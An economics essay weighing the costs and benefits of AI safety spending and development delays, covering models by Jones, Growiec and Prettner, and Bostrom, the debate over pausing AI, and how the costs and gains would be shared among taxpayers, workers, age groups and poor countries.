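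They also make very different assumptions about how much the spending would reduce risk. The $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, that much money would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of the gap is reasonable, because Shulman and Thornley's package addresses three dangers and includes catastrophes that some people survive. Much of the rest comes from the shape of Jones's curve. He specifies effectiveness by what a whole year's GDP would achieve and assumes that risk falls smoothly from the first dollar. If a few cheap measures provide much of the risk reduction, the first billions could be many times more effective than the curve implies, and a modest budget could be worthwhile even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

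Lashkari points out that it isn't clear what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. With AI, most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast the technology develops, so an analyst can't price safety spending separately. A rule that delays a powerful model might cost far more than a research grant but also reduce the risk far more. Lashkari adds that some catastrophes, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of political power, would not kill anyone. Neither calculation includes the benefit of preventing them.

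He also questions whether people should average over probabilities that they can't estimate. An alternative is to choose the policy with the best outcome under the least favourable plausible beliefs. In Jones's model, this kind of caution may not favour more spending, although people often assume that it does. One unfavourable belief is that the risk is high and money can't reduce it, and anyone who plans for that case should spend nothing.

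Jones's model contains a single decision, but in practice people learn as they go, as Lashkari also notes. A funder could spend a little on several approaches, see which work, and expand those. Early spending is then useful even if it doesn't reduce the risk itself, because it shows whether larger sums would.

The VSL is another, smaller source of doubt. It is estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley apply it to a change in risk of about 5 in 10,000, which is close enough. Jones applies it to a risk of 1% in his baseline and up to 10% in some simulations, 100 to 1,000 times larger, but his model allows for people finding each further dollar harder to give up. Halving the VSL has the same effect in his equations as halving the risk, but the plausible range for the risk is much wider.

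### What people spend now

Shulman and Thornley put global spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. Spending has since grown well beyond that. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, donors will give much more in 2026 than in 2025. It reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its donations and that Macroscopic Ventures is more than tripling its own. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million this year. Longview, another funder, reports a total on its website that rose from $89 million at the end of last year to $266 million in June. According to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for work on AI.

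*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. None of these sums includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and some donations may appear in more than one funder's total. A fair guess is that donors and governments together spend between several hundred million and a few billion dollars a year.

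Even $3 billion would be about 0.01% of American GDP. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his minimum of 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari puts American investment in AI at about that much, and American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package averages only $1 billion a year, which the world may already be spending.

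The table shows the reduction in the risk of everyone dying at which American spending would break even, assuming a VSL of $10 million and no discounting.

| Yearly spending | Cost per American | Cut in risk that each year's spending must buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $3 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $10 billion | $29 | 1 in 340,000 |
| $100 billion | $290 | 1 in 34,000 |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $910 | 1 in 11,000 |

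In his 2025 slides, Jones calls $100 billion straightforward to justify, but in his baseline that would reduce the risk by about 1 in 87,000, well below what the table requires. Spending $10 billion is much easier to justify. If the risk is 1%, the money has to remove only one part in 3,400 of it each year, and a tenfold increase in a young field's budget could plausibly do that. The case weakens as budgets grow, because good researchers and projects run out. To be justified, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would have to remove about a tenth of a 1% risk.

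Passing this test doesn't make AI safety the best use of the money. A donor who could give to global health instead faces a harder comparison than a government that asks only whether benefits exceed costs.

### What democracies will accept

Shulman and Thornley count mainly the living for a political reason as well as an economic one. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", because it would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed it might pay scientists to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for it all. Voters would remove such a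 government, so the policy couldn't last. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis rarely makes people pay much more than the protection is worth to them, and American agencies already use the method.

The argument is persuasive about what governments can do, but it doesn't settle what they owe to future people. Politicians sometimes persuade voters to accept a moral cause that most voters initially rejected. Longtermists could also avoid the overshoot by accepting Cowen and Parfit's cap on what one generation must give up. But the cap only limits spending, while cost-benefit analysis estimates how much safety a government should expect from each billion dollars spent below that limit.

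Shulman and Thornley propose also counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They cite American precedents. For example, the Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build such refuges because they would save few people now alive.

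The amount that citizens would pay isn't fixed. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today. These answers show only that opinions can change, because the survey asked how bad extinction is and respondents didn't have to pay anything.

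Shulman and Thornley also expect that a policy based on present people's interests would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. They argue that the best projects would pass either test and that further spending would add little. This is plausible if a few cheap measures remove most of the avoidable danger, but it fails if safety is expensive throughout, as in Jones's baseline. In that baseline, once the full cost is counted, the interests of people now alive justify no spending, while a government that also valued an equal number of future people would spend 5% of GDP and remove about 30% of the risk that money can reduce.

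## When faster AI progress is worth a risk of extinction, and what delay costs

So far the cost of safety has mostly been money. Safety can also mean getting the benefits of AI later or giving them up altogether. If those benefits include very fast growth and cures for most diseases, the loss could far exceed any research budget, and avoiding it might justify some risk of extinction.

### Trading survival for growth

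In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a yearly chance h of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that if people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever.

Running the AI for one more year adds a fraction g to consumption in every later year, and puts all those years at risk with probability h. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the extra year is worthwhile as long as

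h · v < g

Population size and the discount rate don't appear because they multiply both sides equally. Jones puts v at 6 for Americans today. A yearly risk of 2% is too high from the start, since 2% × 6 is 12%, more than the 10% growth. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (η). If η is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If η is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so consumption has to grow by only 57%.

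| η | Years to run the AI at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In this model, the economy grows only if society runs the AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that extends Jones's work, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year in the years without AI. With η just above 1, this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. When η is 2, ordinary growth can remove the case for running it. For example, if people discount wellbeing at 2%, the extra growth from the first year is worth about 2 years of today's consumption, while the expected loss from the added risk is equivalent to 3.25 years.

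Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth of 2%. Society chooses once between using AI forever and never using it, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
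| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. With η at 2 and v at 6, a year of life today has a wellbeing of 6 and the ceiling is 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's income forever, unlimited consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would eventually bring them close to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers values above 1.

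### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk of extinction roughly sixfold when η is 2 and AI brings 10% growth. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do, so the ceiling on wellbeing no longer limits the benefit.

In Jones's model, deaths shrink the future population just as discounting shrinks its weight. If wellbeing is at its ceiling, the value of the future is proportional to

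1 / (ρ − b + m)

where b is the yearly birth rate and m is the yearly death rate. Jones sets ρ − b to 1%. Cutting m from 1% to 0.5% lowers the denominator from 2% to 1.5%, so the future without AI is worth three-quarters of the future with it. A planner should accept up to a 25% risk for the longer lives alone. Higher consumption accounts for the rest of the figures in the right-hand columns.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also halves mortality. When Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, the largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with η at 2. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The denominator is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the longer lives make the future 11 times as valuable.

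This result depends heavily on the size of the population. The birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without permanent growth, in which births per year stay constant and AI doubles lifespans. The population doubles, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction. But if the planet could support only a fixed number of people, doubling lifespans would halve the number of births. The total number of years lived would stay the same, and this planner would accept no risk for the longer lives.

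People alive today would gain from living longer whatever happened to the birth rate. Jones's case for accepting large risks is therefore more convincing for them than for future generations, even though his figures appear to show the opposite.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over society's main decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows much faster, at 30% a year in their main example. If its goals don't match, everyone dies. Without a takeover, growth is 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction.

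With η at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, a planner should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion have 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner also ask how far away extinction would have to be if it were certain to follow the takeover. Their results for 30% growth are below.

| ρ | Largest immediate risk, η = 1 | Largest immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, η = 1 | Earliest acceptable date, η = 1.5 |
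| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 years | 118 years |

A patient planner insists on a later date of extinction because she gives more weight to the years after it. With η at 1, however, a more patient planner is more willing to accept an immediate risk, because faster growth adds to wellbeing without limit and a lower ρ gives more weight to distant years, when the gain is largest.

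Growiec and Prettner present this as a general effect of patience, but in their own figures for η = 1.5, greater patience mostly lowers the risk worth taking. At that value, wellbeing has a ceiling that people would approach with or without AI. AI only gets them close to it sooner, which matters little to a very patient planner. Jones also finds that patience lowers the risk worth taking for wealth alone.

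### How the value of life produces the 0.28%

Jones's limits on acceptable extinction risk are a few percent when AI brings only wealth. Growiec and Prettner's limit is more than ten times lower, although they assume faster growth and a lower η. Most of the difference comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model.

Jones sets the value of life directly, to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set the wellbeing of someone at subsistence level to zero, the same as death, and measure consumption C in multiples of that level. C and η then determine the value of life. The calculation below works backwards from the 0.28% to find the value they used.

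1. With η at 1.5, their formula for wellbeing is u(C) = 2(1 − 1/√C).
2. If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at rate g, the value of the whole future is W = 2[1/ρ − x/(ρ + g/2)], where x is 1/√C₀.
3. The planner accepts an immediate risk up to p = 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is the value without the takeover and W_A is the value if it goes well. With ρ at 3% and growth of 1.75% and 30%, this becomes p = 20.25x / (33.33 − 5.56x).
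4. A p of 0.28% requires an x of about 0.0046. Today's consumption C₀ is then about 47,000 times subsistence.
5. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is u(C₀)/(u′(C₀) · C₀), which equals 2(√C₀ − 1). At 47,000 times subsistence, that is about 430.

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones values the remaining 40 years of life at 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. A value of 430 is almost 100 times higher and would put the VSL close to $1 billion instead of the usual $10 million or so. The figure of 47,000 is also close to an American's annual consumption in dollars, which would correspond to a person being able to subsist on one dollar a year.

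Setting the value of a year of life to 4.5 makes √C₀ equal to 3.25 and x about 0.308. The acceptable risk is then 6.23/31.62, or about 20%, instead of 0.28%. The same change at other values of η, with ρ still at 3%, gives:

| η | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner's figures | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
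| 1 | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 430 years' consumption | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 47,000 years' consumption | 0.001% | 10% |

In the published figures, raising η from 1 to 2 divides the acceptable risk by about 40,000. With the value of life held fixed, the same change divides it by less than seven. Most of the apparent effect of η in the paper therefore comes from valuing life more highly.

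The 20% isn't reliable either. Like Jones's formula, it fails at low incomes, since it implies that life stops being worth living at about $5,300 a year. If the threshold were $1,000, a year of life would be worth 13 years' consumption and the acceptable risk would be about 8%. This simple formula can't match both what Americans pay for safety and how people feel about life in poverty. Matching what people now pay for safety seems better here, because the choice concerns gains above today's consumption. On either assumption, the limit is much closer to Jones's few percent than to 0.28%.

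Under the recalibration, with η at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, a planner would also accept certain extinction after 56 years, instead of 196. She would accept an 84% chance of extinction after 50 years, compared with the 1.2% that Growiec and Prettner give for nearly the same case. Few people who care about their grandchildren would agree to that. She accepts so much risk because, at a discount rate of 3% a year, wellbeing in 50 years counts for less than a quarter as much as wellbeing today. If ρ is 0.5%, the median in the survey of economists, she would accept at most a 10% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction no sooner than about 460 years from now.

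Growiec and Prettner also consider a yearly risk of extinction that rises as people consume more. With η at 1.5, their planner then rejects AI unless the risk rises so slowly that they can't numerically distinguish the rise from zero.

### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. They set η at 1, which they regard as the cautious choice. At 30% growth and a ρ of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

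With η at 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of C, and the share of consumption that people keep is

e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)) = e^(−0.1 × (10.76 + 10)) ≈ 0.125

This result depends much less on the value of life, because with η at 1 that value is already only about 11 years' consumption. Lowering it to 4.5 years still gives 77%.

Consumption grows by 30% a year in this calculation, which makes giving up seven-eighths of one's income less extreme than it sounds. People would start on an eighth of what they consume today, return to today's level after about seven years, and remain seven years behind where they could have been. Plenty of people might accept that delay to remove a one-in-ten chance of death, provided they could live through the first few years.

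Growiec and Prettner make a weaker case for paying to remove small risks. They report that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even at the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But their calculation uses a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, which add up to about 2%, some 200 times his estimate. Those are the risks if AI takes over, and LeCun thinks a takeover very unlikely, at least in the figures that Growiec and Prettner assign to him.

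They conclude that humanity invests far too little in AI safety. Their figures show that people would pay a great deal for complete safety, but don't include an estimate of how much safety the money would buy. As in Jones's model of safety spending, a high value on survival justifies a large budget only if the spending would make AI safer.

### What a year's delay costs people now alive

Besides spending money on safety, developers can wait, which gives researchers time to make AI safer before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. But during the delay, people go on dying of conditions that AI might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

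He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk p satisfies

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The limit is about 97%. If AI gave people only 20 more years, it would be 33%.

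A person could reasonably prefer 40 years of life to a 3% chance of 1,400, so a higher life expectancy doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom's later models allow extra years to be worth less as life gets longer. Discounting also makes a large difference, because most of the gain is centuries away. If people discount their own future at 1% a year and face a constant yearly chance of dying, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 69%. At a 3% discount rate, it falls to 44%.

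AI also looks more attractive when the alternative is never building it than when the alternative is building it a year later. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would end these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean that 0.75% of people lose their chance of a very long life, while extinction would mean that everyone does. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

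At a VSL of $10 million, a year's delay costs about $75,000 per person, or about $1,400 a week. The 0.1-point cut in the running example would justify a delay of at most seven weeks. Paying $1,000 for that cut is much better than waiting a year for it. The cost of delay is proportional to the number of deaths AI would prevent, so if it prevented only a tenth as many, a year's delay would cost $7,500 per person.

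A fuller calculation includes discounting and the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before AI arrives and m₁ the chance afterwards. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A successful launch is worth q₁/(ρ + m₁) to each survivor. Waiting a year gives her a year of quality q₀, but reduces the value of the launch to her by a share ρ + m₀. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than

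(ρ + m₀)(1 − p) − (ρ + m₁) · q₀/q₁

The table gives this threshold in percentage points, with m₀ at 0.75% and a post-AI life expectancy of 1,400 years. The middle column assumes that life becomes a third better, which is the largest gain possible from wealth in Jones's formula when η is 1.5.

| Risk if launched now | ρ | Same quality of life | A third better | Twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
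| 1% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Discounting is a reason to wait if AI only lengthens life, because the extra years are far away and the danger is close, but it becomes a reason to hurry if AI also makes life much better, because people want the better years soon. Bostrom finds the same reversal. At a 1% risk and a ρ of 3%, the thresholds in the last two columns are higher than the total risk, so no amount of safety progress would justify the wait.

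In Bostrom's timing model, AI becomes safer the longer developers wait. He finds that they should usually launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years, and much longer only if the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon passes, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little.

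The model assumes that everyone faces the same constant chance of dying each year. A chance that matches 40 years of remaining life would be 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual death rate, because most people alive are far from old age. Using it would overstate how many people die during a short delay. But those who do die are mostly old or ill, and Bostrom finds that giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch.

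In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a note introducing the paper's forum version, Bostrom warns that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors that he leaves out, including the interests of future people.

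### What it costs later people

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took future generations' interests into account and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could last for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the future. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then justify waiting ten million years, provided future people count without a discount. The 0.1-point cut from the running example would justify waiting a million years, compared with seven weeks if only people alive today count.

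A more modest view of the future gives less extreme results. Suppose AI would permanently double wellbeing, and the extinction hazard from other causes, h, is 0.1% a year with or without AI. Delaying AI by a year then loses half of one year's improved wellbeing, or (ρ + h)/2 of the future's value, where ρ is the discount rate on future wellbeing. If ρ is zero, the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. If ρ is 1.5%, it has to cut the risk by 0.8 points, slightly more than people now alive would require. Someone who discounts at 1.5% therefore can't cite future generations as a reason to be much more patient than people now alive would be.

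Delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers that AI might prevent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these against the danger from AI itself, and is surprised how easily a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity. Ord's estimates imply a little under 7% existential risk from sources other than AI over the next century, or about 0.07% a year. If AI would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone who gives no weight to growth or present deaths. This is about a tenth of the reduction that people now alive would require. AI might also make engineered pandemics or war more likely, in which case an even smaller reduction would justify waiting.

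### Whether slowing down is worth it

Jones asks whether to accept a fixed risk, as do Growiec and Prettner. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, thinks this is the wrong way to look at the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the comparison with rolling dice and says that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build and govern AI.

Houlden estimates how much a pause must lower extinction risk to be worthwhile. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. It then raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety, and the pause lowers that value by up to about 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the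 best length for a pause if the risk keeps falling throughout it. His original answer was 13 years in one case and zero in many others. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases. His calculations include growth but not the lives that AI medicine might save, so they leave out much of the harm a pause would do to people alive today.

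Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve AI more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

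Amodei's proposal passes a cost-benefit test on his own estimate of the risk, even if future people count for nothing. If AI ended all mortality and nobody discounted, a two-year delay would be as bad for people now alive as adding about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Amodei has put that risk at 10–25%, so halving it would remove at least five points. If the risk is only 1%, the delay can't be worth it for present people, because even eliminating the risk would remove only one point. A delay that halves the risk breaks even when the risk is about 3%. Delay may also do less harm than this estimate implies, because people would keep using existing AI in medicine.

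So far Anthropic has promised to wait much less than a year. In the November essay, Amodei said that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research into making later models more capable. Even if this wait delayed all of AI's benefits by 14 days, it would be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 points. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short to make AI safe. The waits would total 84 days over the six further generations of models he considers.

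Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because America's lead over China is too short for the country to delay that long alone. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If they did, a delay by democratic countries could give up the benefits without reducing the risk. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

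If AI could otherwise end all mortality immediately, a ten-year delay would lower the average chance of survival for people now alive by about seven percentage points. The delay would be in their interest only if the risk of extinction from AI started above seven percent and the ten years removed most of it. For someone who gives future people full weight, reducing that risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to justify the same delay, even if AI could remove every other existential risk that Ord counts.

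## Who pays for AI safety and who gains from it

A delay that benefits people on average can still harm many of them, and a cost-benefit total doesn't show which people are harmed. The total also depends on how much money each person has, because analysts value a gain by how much its recipient would pay for it.

### Why adding up money favours the rich

Suppose the average income in a country is $80,000, and the amount people will pay for safety rises in proportion to their income. The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is then worth $2,500 to someone who earns $20,000, $10,000 to someone who earns the average, and $40,000 to someone who earns $320,000. The richest of the three accounts for 76% of the total value, though all three get the same protection.

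Analysts can correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by how much an extra dollar does for her. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, gives the usual formula:

weight = (person's income / reference income)^(−η)

He uses the median as the reference income, while the table uses the average. With η at 1.5, a dollar to someone with a quarter of the average income counts 4^1.5 = 8 times as much as a dollar to someone with the average income.

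| Income | Weight | Value of the 0.1-point cut | Weighted value | Weighted cost of paying $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 8 | $2,500 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| $80,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $320,000 | 0.125 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $125 |

The purchase passes the cost-benefit test for each of the three, with or without weights. But the protection is worth less than $1,000 to someone with an income below $8,000, so a flat charge of $1,000 would leave her worse off. If everyone instead paid 1.25% of their income, the protection would be worth ten times what each person paid.

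American agencies already use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for rich and poor, which in effect gives extra weight to poor people's benefits but not to their costs. An agency would record a $10,000 gain for someone with an income of $6,000, even though the protection is worth only $750 to her and she would rather keep the $1,000 it costs her.

The weights are sensitive to η. Acland reports estimates between 1.2 and 2.0, which would put the weight at a quarter of average income between 5 and 16. He caps the weights at 5 for the poor and sets a floor of 0.2 for the rich, so that effects on the poorest people don't outweigh everything else. He concedes that these limits are arbitrary.

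### Weights or taxes

Many economists would have governments choose policies by their unweighted net benefit and leave redistribution to taxes and welfare payments. Suppose a man has an income of $80,000 and a woman has an income of $20,000. A safety rule would cost him $5,000 and be worth $1,000 to her. If analysts give her gain a weight of 8, it counts as $8,000 and the rule passes. But both of them would be better off if he gave her $2,000 instead.

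OMB's short-lived 2023 guidance on regulations included distributional weights, with η set at 1.4. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine official reviewers thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised.

The reply is that the $2,000 may never be paid. If nobody changes the tax system, the poorer person gets help from the rule or not at all. Hypothetical compensation between generations has the same weakness. The case for leaving redistribution to taxes also assumes a government that can tax the winners and pay the losers. No government can do that for an American shareholder and a farmer in Malawi, so weights are easier to defend when a policy's effects cross borders.

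### Taxpayers, AI firms and their owners

Taxpayers fund research grants and public testing institutes. Spending $10 billion a year would cost $29 per American, too little for it to matter much how the cost is divided. Spending 1% of GDP would cost $910 per American, and a flat charge of that size would take 4.6% of a $20,000 income but only 0.3% of a $320,000 one.

AI firms bear the cost of their own tests and delayed releases, unless they can pass it on in higher prices. Most of the remaining cost falls on few people, because share ownership is concentrated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for American share ownership, compared with 0.42 for income, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,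 and Social Transformation* (2026) cites evidence that firms investing more in AI grew faster, but the gains were concentrated among larger firms.

Rich owners have much to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from more money. In Jones's formula for wellbeing, with η at 1.5, an average American would accept at most a 25% risk of death for unlimited wealth. Someone who already consumes 100 times as much would accept at most 2.5%. If owners take larger risks, they must want something besides consumption, think the risk is smaller, or expect rivals to go ahead anyway. Growiec (2024) emphasises rivalry in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, arguing that companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be dangerous, partly because the winner's goals could shape humanity's whole future.

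### Workers whose jobs AI changes

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers into three groups. As AI improves, wages fall for workers it can replace, such as translators and routine coders. Wages rise faster than GDP for those who build AI, such as machine learning engineers, and in line with GDP for everyone else, such as nurses and teachers.

The gap between the first two groups follows from the price of AI. While replaceable workers and AI do the same tasks, the price of AI has to equal the workers' wage, w_S. Competition also drives that price down to the cost of producing AI, which depends on AI productivity A and on the wages of the people who make it. Those people include both engineers, who earn w_C, and some of the replaceable workers. If engineers account for a share a of the cost, and Φ is a constant, then

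w_S = w_S^(1−a) · w_C^a / (ΦA), so w_C / w_S = (ΦA)^(1/a)

If a is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of engineers' wages to replaceable workers' wages, however many people there are in each group.

Slower progress therefore protects replaceable workers but reduces the other two groups' pay rises. A safety rule could have a similar effect if it left only one developer in business. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI, so fewer workers are replaced, but total output is lower.

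The model is theoretical, and there is less evidence on wages than on productivity. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, controlled studies find substantial productivity gains on particular tasks, especially for less experienced workers, but don't establish that employers pass those gains on in wages.

### The sick, the old and the young

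Someone whose pay AI would halve from $50,000 gains $25,000 in wages from a year's delay. Whether she should want the delay also depends on her age. Suppose AI would end all mortality on arrival and restore everyone's youth. A 30-year-old American has roughly a 0.15% chance of dying during the year's wait, which costs her about $15,000 at a VSL of $10 million. She therefore gains from the delay overall, even if it makes AI no safer.

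An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying during a one-year delay and usually has no wages to protect. For the delay to benefit him, it has to cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. The 0.1-point cut would justify a delay of about eight months for the 30-year-old and one week for the 80-year-old. People of any age with a fatal illness stand to lose as much from a delay as he does, or more.

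Old people also gain less from paying for safety if AI doesn't extend their lives. In the running example, the danger comes in ten years. A 20-year-old can expect to have about 48 years left by then, so at $240,000 a year the 0.1-point cut in risk is worth about $11,500 to her. An 80-year-old has about a 40% chance of reaching 90 and would then have a little over four years left, so the cut is worth about $400 to her. On purely selfish grounds, the $1,000 purchase stops being worthwhile in a person's early seventies.

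Agencies that use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for all ages hide the difference between what older and younger people gain from AI safety. Many older people would gladly pay for their grandchildren's safety, but a government shouldn't assume that they gain as much themselves. The young gain the most, though they tend to have less money, and public borrowing would leave them with more of the bill.

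### People in poor countries

If extinction is possible, people in poor countries face the same risk as Americans, but they can't vote for the governments that regulate the leading AI companies. American cost-benefit analyses normally place no value on their lives.

Adding up willingness to pay across the world would not help poor people much. If payments are proportional to income, someone on $2,000 a year would pay about $250 for the 0.1-point cut, so 40 such people would count as much as one average American. An uncapped weight at η = 1.5 raises the value of that person's safety to about $63,000, more than six times the American's, while Acland's cap limits it to $1,250. Since both people get the same protection, the simplest approach is to value their lives equally and weight only the money each pays.

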